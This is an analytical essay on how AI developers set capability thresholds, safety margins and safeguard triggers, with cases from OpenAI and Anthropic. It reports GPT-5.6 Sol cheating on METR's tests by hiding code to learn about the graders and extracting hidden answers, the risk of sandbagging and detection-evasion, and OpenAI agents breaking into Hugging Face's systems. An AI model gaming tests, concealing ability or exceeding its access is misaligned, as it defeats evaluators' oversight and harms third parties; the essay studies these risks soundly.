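Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI admitted that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", its definition of High, and described its approach as precautionary.

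The test results pointed in different directions:

- On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the system did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On finding errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but remained below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, who scored 42%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
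- Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. Beginners would still lack practical skills, and its mistakes could set back even a partly experienced person by months.

OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so the experts' findings alone would hardly have justified a High rating. OpenAI relied on the trend across its models, which had already been "on the cusp" of High and were getting slightly better with each release. A developer that compares each model only with the one before can call every step minor and never act, even if the steps together cross the threshold.

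Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). That is close to the decision rule in everyday language. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the rating as a precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking a precautionary rating too, in almost the same words.

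OpenAI's rules were less explicit than Anthropic's about what to do in this situation. Its Preparedness Framework lists three possible next steps after a round of tests: finding that the model has crossed the threshold, finding that it has not, or asking for deeper research. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include treating a model as High without a finding. The framework's rule for starting work on safeguards early uses the words "appears likely". Read literally, "likely" means a probability above 50%, and OpenAI acted on ChatGPT agent with less certainty than that.

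Neither company published a probability or an estimate of F and M, so outsiders cannot check whether either followed the rule. "Could not rule out" can describe a 3% chance or a 40% chance. Taken literally, the phrase would cover every model, because no test lowers the probability to zero. A stated cutoff, even a rough one such as 2%, would let a developer decide when it has enough evidence to stop worrying.

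### Why precaution persuades few outsiders

A developer that acts on a small probability may lack the evidence to persuade others to act. Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, when it rewrote its commitments. It had planned to add safeguards when a model reached a threshold, and hoped to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. But some models had clearly approached a threshold, and Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it. It added safeguards in those cases as a precaution, but wrote that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case for taking multilateral action".

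Anthropic called this range of doubt a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

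The invented test shows why this is likely to happen. A flagged model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, ten times the probability the developer needs to act. But if the developer tells a government that the model is dangerous, it will be wrong four times in five. A law that binds a whole industry also costs much more than one company's filters, so legislators have a higher F and reasonably ask for more evidence. There is a wide range of probabilities between the two bars in which the developer is right to act alone but is unlikely to convince anyone else. A trigger that fires early will often fire in that range.

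According to Anthropic, uncertainty was only part of the problem. It also blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the fact that no company could put the safeguards at the highest levels in place alone. Better tests would therefore not necessarily have led to wider action.

A developer can still make an honest case for precautions based on a 20% chance. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, and a government could require precautions on the same grounds. That argument needs estimates of both p and M, and a developer who says only "we are not sure" has given neither.

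### Objections from users

F rises quickly when safeguards get in the way of ordinary work. The rule also applies within the safeguards, where an automatic filter must decide whether to block each request. OpenAI set its filters for ChatGPT agent to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe ones. On a deliberately difficult test set, its second-stage filter caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. In normal use, dangerous requests are much rarer, which increases the share of flags that are false alarms, but borderline cases are rarer too, which reduces it.

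Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how such a choice affects users. When its safeguards flag a request about biology, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The burden is uneven, since a biologist may trigger them many times a day and a novelist never. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reported that Anthropic defended the choice by saying that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic", which is an argument about M.

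An anonymous biologist made a much harsher case in Cremieux's opinion piece *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. If regulators required every model to have Fable 5's original restrictions, the biologist wrote, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist's greater fear was that dramatic warnings without good public evidence would provoke heavy-handed regulation and delay new treatments. If that is right, F includes the illnesses that go uncured because research slows, and it could be many times larger than a developer's own estimate.

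A larger F raises the bar, but F can grow a good deal before the decision changes. If F were ten times as large in the invented example, M would be only 5 times F and the bar would be 17%. A flagged model, with a 20% chance of being dangerous, would still narrowly justify action. If F were 20 times as large, the bar would be 29% and the developer should ignore the alarm. The biologist's objection therefore matters most where the evidence of danger is weak and the restrictions are broad.

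The other answer is to reduce the burden of false alarms. On 7 August 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology requests handed to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to that model, so some professional researchers gained little. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version reduced false alarms about cybersecurity by 60% and came with an access programme for biologists. Part of the cybersecurity gain came from a rule change that let users search for software flaws but not build attacks that exploit them.

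These improvements weaken the objection, but they also suggest that the first version blocked a lot unnecessarily. Anthropic had said it tuned the safeguards conservatively so it could release the model both safely and quickly. A later release would therefore have inconvenienced users less.

### Objections about trust and competition

After repeated false alarms, people may ignore the next one. If four alarms in five are false and the cases are independent, there is about a 51% chance that the first three are all false. An observer could easily conclude that the developer always exaggerates, even though it is following the best available rule. Safeguards may also prevent a dangerous model from causing harm, so the public can't tell from the absence of a disaster which alarms were justified.

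Developers can protect their credibility by announcing the probability along with the action, then reporting whether the warning proved right. OpenAI later confirmed its warning about Astra. Publishing false alarms would be just as useful, because readers could then compare their actual rate with the rate they had been told to expect.

Hiding the safeguards does not solve the problem. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for including invisible safeguards in Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen them because it could target them more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" because users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why. Although false alarms were rare, Anthropic had left the loss of trust out of F.

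Precaution also costs the developer money. Constantin put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow its releases. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later described the pause on its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage and said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

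The developer bears most of these costs itself, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. Suppose M is 50 times F for society as a whole, but the developer would bear only a twentieth of the harm. For the developer, M is then 2.5 times F, and its bar is 29% instead of 2%. In the invented example, a purely self-interested developer would release the flagged model without safeguards. Common standards of the kind OpenAI has proposed would reduce F, because a company loses less ground to rivals that have to take the same precautions. Liability for damage would increase the developer's share of M.

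A final difficulty arises if M is almost unlimited. If a miss could be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 0.01%, and even the cleared models in the example are 30 times above it. The developer would have to protect every model, so testing would be pointless. One reply is that M includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. Where a criminal could get the same help from another company's unprotected model, that harm may be a small part of the total. Developers can also match the response to the probability, with light monitoring for every model and heavy restrictions only for those that a test has flagged.

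### The costs of a wrong level on a ladder

A capability ladder has its own F and M. F is the cost of declaring a level too early, and M is the cost of declaring it too late.

| Scale | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a miss (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard trigger | blocked users, extra computing, slower releases, ground lost to rivals, weaker trust | the severe harm that safeguards would have prevented |
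| Capability ladder | money and attention spent on abilities that systems lack, less credibility for the next claim | plans based on an outdated picture, late preparation for changes in work and education |

On a capability ladder, declaring Competent AGI a year too early seems about as harmful as declaring it a year too late, because either mistake gives readers the wrong picture for a year. If the harm is equal, the threshold for declaring a level is a 50% probability that it has been reached, and the ladder's authors should report whichever level is more likely.

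That assumption is a judgement, and there are reasons to doubt it. Scientists usually demand strong evidence for a positive claim and tolerate some delay in recognising a true one, which implies that F is larger than M. If a premature claim is three times as bad as a late one, the bar is 75%. Someone who worries that governments will be unprepared might reverse the ratio and get 25%. The choice of bar matters only for borderline systems, since a model with a 90% chance of having reached a level clears all three.

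For the people who declare that a level has been reached, one kind of error is often worse than the other. A company that sells AI, or the chips it runs on, gains from an early announcement, while a critic who has long said that AGI is far away may lose face by conceding too soon. A miss and a false alarm are more likely to be equally bad for a ladder's readers than for the people who announce its levels, which is a reason to leave the verdict to a panel with no stake in it.

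A miss and a false alarm are no longer equally serious once somebody attaches an action to a level. If a government waits for a declaration of AGI before it prepares for mass unemployment, a late declaration could do far more harm than an early one. Lowering the ladder's bar to 2% would be a poor remedy, because it would give the AGI label to systems with only a small chance of having reached AGI, and most of those would not deserve it.

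Someone rating a model on a capability ladder can also leave a doubtful case open. They can report a 40% chance that the model is Competent, and each reader can apply a bar that suits the decision at hand. With a safety trigger, the developer has to choose on the day of release, because the model will be released either with the safeguards or without them.

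## Safety margins for uncertain measurement

A developer that has decided to act on a small probability of danger still has to choose the test score at which it will act. A score can be lower than the model's true ability, so the developer has to set this trigger below the danger level, with a safety margin large enough to cover the likely errors. Chance affects the result, especially if the test has few hard tasks. Testers may not bring out everything the model can do, and users may find ways to improve it after the test. The model may also behave differently during a test than in normal use. Running more tasks reduces the effect of chance but does little about the other errors.

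### Chance and the shortage of hard tasks

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

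METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Each end of the range differs from the estimate by a factor of 2.16. Because the error multiplies or divides the result, it is easier to count in doublings of task length than in minutes, and here it could be about 1.1 doublings in either direction. If the range is a 95% interval, as in METR's later work, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is a little over half a doubling.

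The measurement became much less certain with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

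| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice of scoring rule affected the estimate more than chance did. The interval for the standard method spans three doublings, while counting cheating as success raises the estimate by more than four and a half doublings. Discarding the cheating attempts also affected the result, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

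METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard method gives the lowest figure because the model gets no credit for work it did not do as asked. A low figure is cautious for a claim about progress, but the cautious choice for a safeguard trigger is a high one. A model that finds the answers by breaking into the test software has shown some skill, possibly one that matters for cyberattacks, and the standard method does not count it.

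METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, which led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is weaker support than a sound independent measurement, since some of the evidence came from the developer and a trend cannot rule out a sudden jump. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

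Trials with people can also produce too few successes to measure AI's effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked individually on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group used only the internet, and the other also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

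Nine successes among 153 people can't show much. Ten successes with AI against five without would look like a doubling of the success rate, but if AI made no difference, a result at least that favourable to it would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a drop of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at 85.5%. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks.

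The upper end of the interval matters most to a developer choosing a margin. The trial's results make an increase above 2.6-fold unlikely for these models, so the developer would have to ask whether a 2.6-fold increase would be dangerous. A finding of "no significant difference" does not answer that question. The bound was also out of date when the results came out, because developers had already released stronger models.

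### The elicitation gap

A test can give a precise result that is much too low. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability that more effort would bring out, for example through better prompts, tools or further training. Allowing more attempts can change a score a great deal. Some testers count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt would pass 67% of the time. A criminal who can recognise a working answer can try far more than five times.

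Some of the clearest recent measurements come from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where changing only the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and raised GPT-6 Astra's to nearly 100%. Because these are puzzle games, a developer can't use the scores to estimate how much a standard harness understates a model's ability in biology or cyberattack. But the results show that competent testers using a standard harness can miss well over half of the score a model can get.

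Developers try to close the gap by testing as a determined attacker would. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further for the test. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, testers were to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights, and so to test models without safety training.

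The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to meet their legal duties, covers elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, the Code requires elicitation methods to be at least state of the art and to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. Practices in the comparison include flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and best-of-five scoring in weapons tests.

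Too much elicitation can cause the opposite error, so it matters that tests match the likely user. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in using AI and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They got useful step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but the models often gave them wrong answers on a task that needed specialised analysis. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. An expert would probably have got more out of the models, but the lower weapons thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are about beginners. Testers who let experts write the prompts may therefore overestimate how much the models would help a beginner. Testing with beginners gives more realistic results, but they go out of date as people get used to the tools.

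### Improvements after the test

A model can become more capable after a test even if its developer never retrains it, because people learn to write better prompts and build better software around it. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a particular kind of task, can add more capability with a small fraction of the original training effort.

In 2025, Anthropic informally estimated that enhancements after training were increasing effective compute by a factor of 3 a year. Effective compute expresses an improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Anthropic also estimated yearly factors of 4.2 from larger training runs and 2.8 from more efficient algorithms. Multiplied together, the three factors give about 35-fold progress a year. Six months of enhancements after training would alone give a factor of about 1.7.

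Anthropic's rule at the time required new full tests once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested one, or once six months of enhancements had accumulated. Anthropic counted the enhancements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. It also left a safety margin, which it called headroom, in case someone modified or stole the model in the months after a test and then brought it up to the threshold. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

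Repeat testing helps only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after a public release, can keep improving a copy for years, and the developer cannot add safeguards to it. The margin for a model with public weights therefore has to cover every later improvement, not only those of the first half year.

### Models that behave differently during tests

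Testers usually assume that a model performs as well as it can. OpenAI uses the word "sandbagging" for a model's ability and tendency to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from how it performs under real conditions. A model that did this could score low on a dangerous task that it can do.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This suggests that the model could often recognise a test, which is the first requirement for sandbagging. It is not evidence that the model held back, and the model's cheating tended to raise its scores. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

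Sandbagging is harder to allow for than random error because the error may depend on the model's ability. A weak model has few dangerous capabilities to conceal and may not notice that it is being tested. A stronger model may be better at recognising tests and concealing what it can do, so the error could be largest near the danger level, where accuracy matters most.

A clean record can also be misleading. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour in internal use, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour. METR might be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers cannot settle this question with an ordinary round of tests before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

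### How developers and regulators set the margin

The simplest method is a fixed buffer. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set its test trigger a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Anthropic tested again after fourfold growth, so a model that just missed the trigger would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below the danger level at the next test.

The first policy also required new tests after three months of enhancements. At Anthropic's later estimate of a factor of 3 a year, three months contribute a factor of 1.32, for a total of 5.3 (4 × 1.32), which is within the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the period to six months. Six months contribute a factor of 1.73, for a total of 6.9 (4 × 1.73), which would have exceeded a sixfold buffer.

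Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same version, but for a different reason. According to its change log, specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". In Version 2.0, Anthropic asked testers to match the effort expected of attackers and to forecast informally how much further a model might improve. It also replaced preset tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because preset tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary.

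Anthropic was right that nobody could justify the number six with much confidence. But removing it made the company harder to hold to its policy, because outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a stated factor and have no comparable way to check an informal forecast. The policy of July 2026 goes further in the same direction. It calls for a strong argument that a system is safe but doesn't name the tests in advance, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Anthropic could have admitted the same ignorance by setting a provisional buffer with a stated range of uncertainty, which would have left outsiders something to check.

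When a model sandbags, OpenAI's framework says testers should either find a way to elicit its real ability or use a "conservative upper bound" on the results that sandbagging did not affect. If the estimate from those results were a horizon of 10 hours, but they were consistent with anything up to 20, OpenAI would treat the model as a 20-hour model. The margin therefore grows with the uncertainty. However, testers have to know which results are genuine, and OpenAI says it still needs more research on sandbagging. An upper bound can also be too high to be useful. With cheating attempts discarded, the upper bound for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11,400 hours, which is above any danger level a developer is likely to choose.

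Google DeepMind's alert thresholds cover the time between tests. The faster its models improve, or the less often it tests them, the lower an alert threshold has to be.

The EU's Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, a developer defines measurable risk tiers and adds a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for three things:

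- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements to the model after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or inaccurate results from similar assessments in the past
- safeguards that fail because someone circumvents or disables them

Before putting the model on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report describing its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The Code gives no number, and two developers could read its standard, a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", very differently. Its most useful idea is to consider past accuracy. If a developer's last three assessments were all too low, it has a measured reason to widen the next margin. The Code also allows for safeguards failing, which the other methods leave out. That allowance covers the protection a developer adds after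 a model crosses the threshold, so it affects how strong the safeguards must be as well as when to add them.

### A margin calculated in doublings

An invented example shows how the allowances combine. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 32 hours. Testers believe determined users could get the model to do tasks twice as long as it does in the tests, a difference of one doubling. The standard error of the test is half a doubling, close to what METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies. The developer wants to catch a model at the danger level 95% of the time. The choice of 95% depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

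1. Because of the elicitation gap, a model with a true horizon of 32 hours will score about 16 hours in the test.
2. Chance can push the score down further. With a normal distribution, 5% of scores fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the average, which here is 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 doublings.
3. The trigger level is therefore 32 / 2^(1 + 0.82), or about 9 hours.

The calculation uses only the lower tail because a score that is too high cannot cause a miss. Instead of lowering the trigger to 9 hours, the developer could get the same decisions by multiplying each score by 3.5 and comparing the resulting upper bound with 32 hours. Multiplying the scores is better when some tests are more precise than others, because the developer can use a different multiplier for each test.

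| Change to the example | Trigger level |
|---|---|
| none | 9.0 hours |
| four times as many comparable tasks, which halves the standard error | 12.0 hours |
| no elicitation gap | 18.1 hours |
| elicitation gap of two doublings | 4.5 hours |
| half a doubling of improvement after the test | 6.4 hours |
| 99% confidence instead of 95% | 7.1 hours |
| standard error as large as in METR's 11.3-hour reading (about 0.77 doublings) | 6.7 hours |

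Quadrupling the number of tasks raises the trigger by only three hours, and even a test with no chance error would have a trigger of 16 hours. Closing the elicitation gap doubles the trigger, so in this example the developer would do better to put its effort into elicitation than into more tasks. It should also be suspicious of a small estimated gap, because each doubling the estimate misses also doubles the trigger, and developers have a commercial reason to prefer a high one. If testers are unsure about the gap, with a standard error of, say, half a doubling, the trigger falls to 7.1 hours.

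The margin also produces false alarms. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours, half the danger level, would score about 8 hours on average and exceed the 9-hour trigger 36% of the time. A model with a true horizon of 8 hours would exceed it less than 1% of the time. So most false alarms would come from models one or two doublings short of danger, and a fast-moving developer may soon replace such a model with a dangerous one.

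All three of METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol are above 9 hours, so a developer with this hypothetical trigger would have acted whichever scoring rule it chose. The choice would matter if the trigger were 20 hours, because only the standard method would put the model below it. A lower trigger also keeps the decision closer to the range METR's tasks cover. Those tasks take people a day at most, so they give much better information about a 9-hour horizon than about a 32-hour one.

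The example covers only errors in measuring a model's current capabilities. The trigger has to be lower still to allow for growth in capability while the developer builds its safeguards.

### Why a ladder needs no margin

Someone placing GPT-5.6 Sol on a capability ladder could simply report 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If the interval covered two levels, the rater could name both and wait for harder tasks to narrow it. The rater would still have to state the scoring rule, because the interval accounts only for chance, and another rule gives more than 270 hours. ARC Prize deals with this problem by publishing both of its scores for each model, with labels.

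Adding a safety margin would make a ladder less accurate. In the invented example, a rater who added the trigger's margin would describe a 9-hour model as a 32-hour one. It would also distort comparisons between developers, because the margin is larger for a model that testers have measured badly. If two models had the same average score, the one with worse tests could land on a higher level. On a trigger, the larger margin is useful because it gives a developer that tests poorly a reason to act earlier.

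## How early a trigger must fire

In the invented example, a 9-hour trigger would alert the developer at about the time a model becomes dangerous, when the developer may have no safeguards ready. Building and checking safeguards takes time (the lead time), and the developer's models keep improving meanwhile. They also improve between tests, so its best model may score just under the trigger in one test and far above it in the next. The developer therefore has to set the trigger below 9 hours by as much as it expects its models to improve over the lead time plus the gap between tests.

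### The calculation

Growth is easiest to count in doublings of task length:

trigger level = 9 hours / 2^((lead time + gap between tests) / doubling time)

Suppose that task length doubles every four months, that the developer needs six months to build safeguards, and that it tests its best model every two months. Eight months of growth is two doublings, so the trigger falls to a quarter of 9 hours, or about 2.3 hours. The developer needs all eight months if a model only just misses the trigger:

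| Month | Score of the best model | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 2.3 hours | nothing |
| 2 | 3.2 hours | starts building safeguards |
| 8 | 9 hours | has the safeguards ready |

If we allow for the elicitation gap and for chance, 9 hours is the lowest score at which a model could be at the danger level of 32 hours.

If doubling takes seven months, eight months of growth is only 1.14 doublings and the trigger is 4.1 hours. A developer that does not know the doubling time still has to assume one. If it assumes seven months and the true figure is four, its safeguards can arrive more than three months late, whereas if it assumes four and the true figure is seven, they are ready at least six months early. Assuming faster growth is therefore safer, for the same reason that the developer acts on a small probability of danger.

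| Change to the example | Trigger if doubling takes 4 months | Trigger if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
| three months to build safeguards | 3.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| twelve months to build safeguards | 0.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| tests every month | 2.7 hours | 4.5 hours |
| tests every six months | 1.1 hours | 2.7 hours |
| safeguards already built | 6.4 hours | 7.4 hours |

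A trigger can fire a month later if its developer builds safeguards a month faster or shortens the gap between tests by a month. A developer that already tests every two months can't shorten that gap much further, so it gains most by having safeguards ready in advance. Its trigger then has to fire only early enough to cover the gap between tests.

A trigger of 2.3 hours is easier to measure than one of 9 hours, because test suites contain many more tasks of that length. But it relies heavily on a forecast, because two of the 3.8 doublings between 2.3 and 32 hours are expected growth. The formula assumes steady growth, but a developer's models improve in jumps, and one new model may bring several months of progress at once. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. If the doubling time fell to two months, the eight months would contain four doublings and the trigger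 would have to be 34 minutes.

### How long safeguards have taken

The six months in the example are a guess, and developers have published little to check it against. The best-documented case is Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which the company defined in its first policy in September 2023 and activated 20 months later, in May 2025. The standard required security against the theft of model weights as well as protections against misuse, for which Anthropic developed increasingly accurate filters for users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's February 2026 review of the policy gives no separate times for the two parts. Its engineers may have spent much less than 20 months on the work, since no model needed the protections until the end of that period.

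If safeguards took 20 months, the trigger in the example would be about 12 minutes with a four-month doubling time and about an hour with a seven-month one. A 12-minute trigger would fire on models that can do very little. Anthropic avoided that problem by specifying ASL-3 in detail well before it had a model that might need it.

OpenAI has twice warned the public before it applied stricter protections. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. It released ChatGPT agent under High safeguards the next month. On 10 December 2025, Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* reported a similar warning about cybersecurity, which included plans for an advisory group of experienced defenders. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first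 model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

The public therefore had about one month's notice in biology and two in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already begun the work when it gave notice, so these intervals do not measure the lead time. But they suggest that an outside body, such as a government that wants to prepare its hospitals or power companies, cannot count on a developer's announcement coming early enough.

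A developer may be unable to estimate the lead time for the strongest protection. Anthropic cites a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute. The report's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, such as those of leading states. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Lowering the trigger from 2.3 hours to 1 hour would not solve this, because the developer does not control how long that help will take. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models reached the higher levels, but wrote in 2026 that government action had moved slowly. An early warning is still useful, mainly as a reason to ask for help.

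### Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's experience with Astra in the summer of 2026 shows what happens when a model reaches a threshold before the developer has finished preparing for it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, and checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

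A few weeks later, OpenAI spent several days on internal tests and expert assessments of Astra. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began to monitor every use of the model with tools, and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

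Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company was moving them one by one into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, was also on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's own post stated only that the model "may" meet the threshold.

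On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run under new security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, based on benchmarks and expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but restricted its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because of extra safety work.

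Once a model is Critical in cybersecurity, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new requirements and let the rest continue, including some Astra training and tests.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on how one reads it. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out. The halt also ends when OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which could be well before it has built or tested them. On this literal reading, the stricter requirements of August satisfied the rule before it took effect. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, because it wrote in the same framework that models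 forecast to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development and "extreme caution". It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not, so it had not prepared a Critical standard as it had said it would.

The first High model in cybersecurity gave OpenAI about six months' warning of a possible Critical one. The company used some of that time to strengthen its safeguards with each release after February. In a test of attempts to get round its protections, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards for development were much less advanced than those for users, although the Critical level calls for both. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of its own research environment did not cover all training and testing with tools. According to Constantin, it was not running on the model that broke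 into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

Other developers might have had no threshold to apply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared the cybersecurity thresholds of three companies in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) and found that Google DeepMind had no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic had dropped cybersecurity as a category from its policy in February 2026 but continued to test for it.

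### Markers placed ahead of a trigger

A developer can gain time by choosing a lower capability level or an easily measured quantity as a marker for when to prepare or test again. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement works mainly as such a marker. A model reaches it when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. At that level OpenAI requires only stronger security, not the safeguards against misuse that it requires in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that reaching High suggests AI may be starting to speed up research, and that by then the company must have made significant progress on the large investments in safety and security that the Critical threshold will require.

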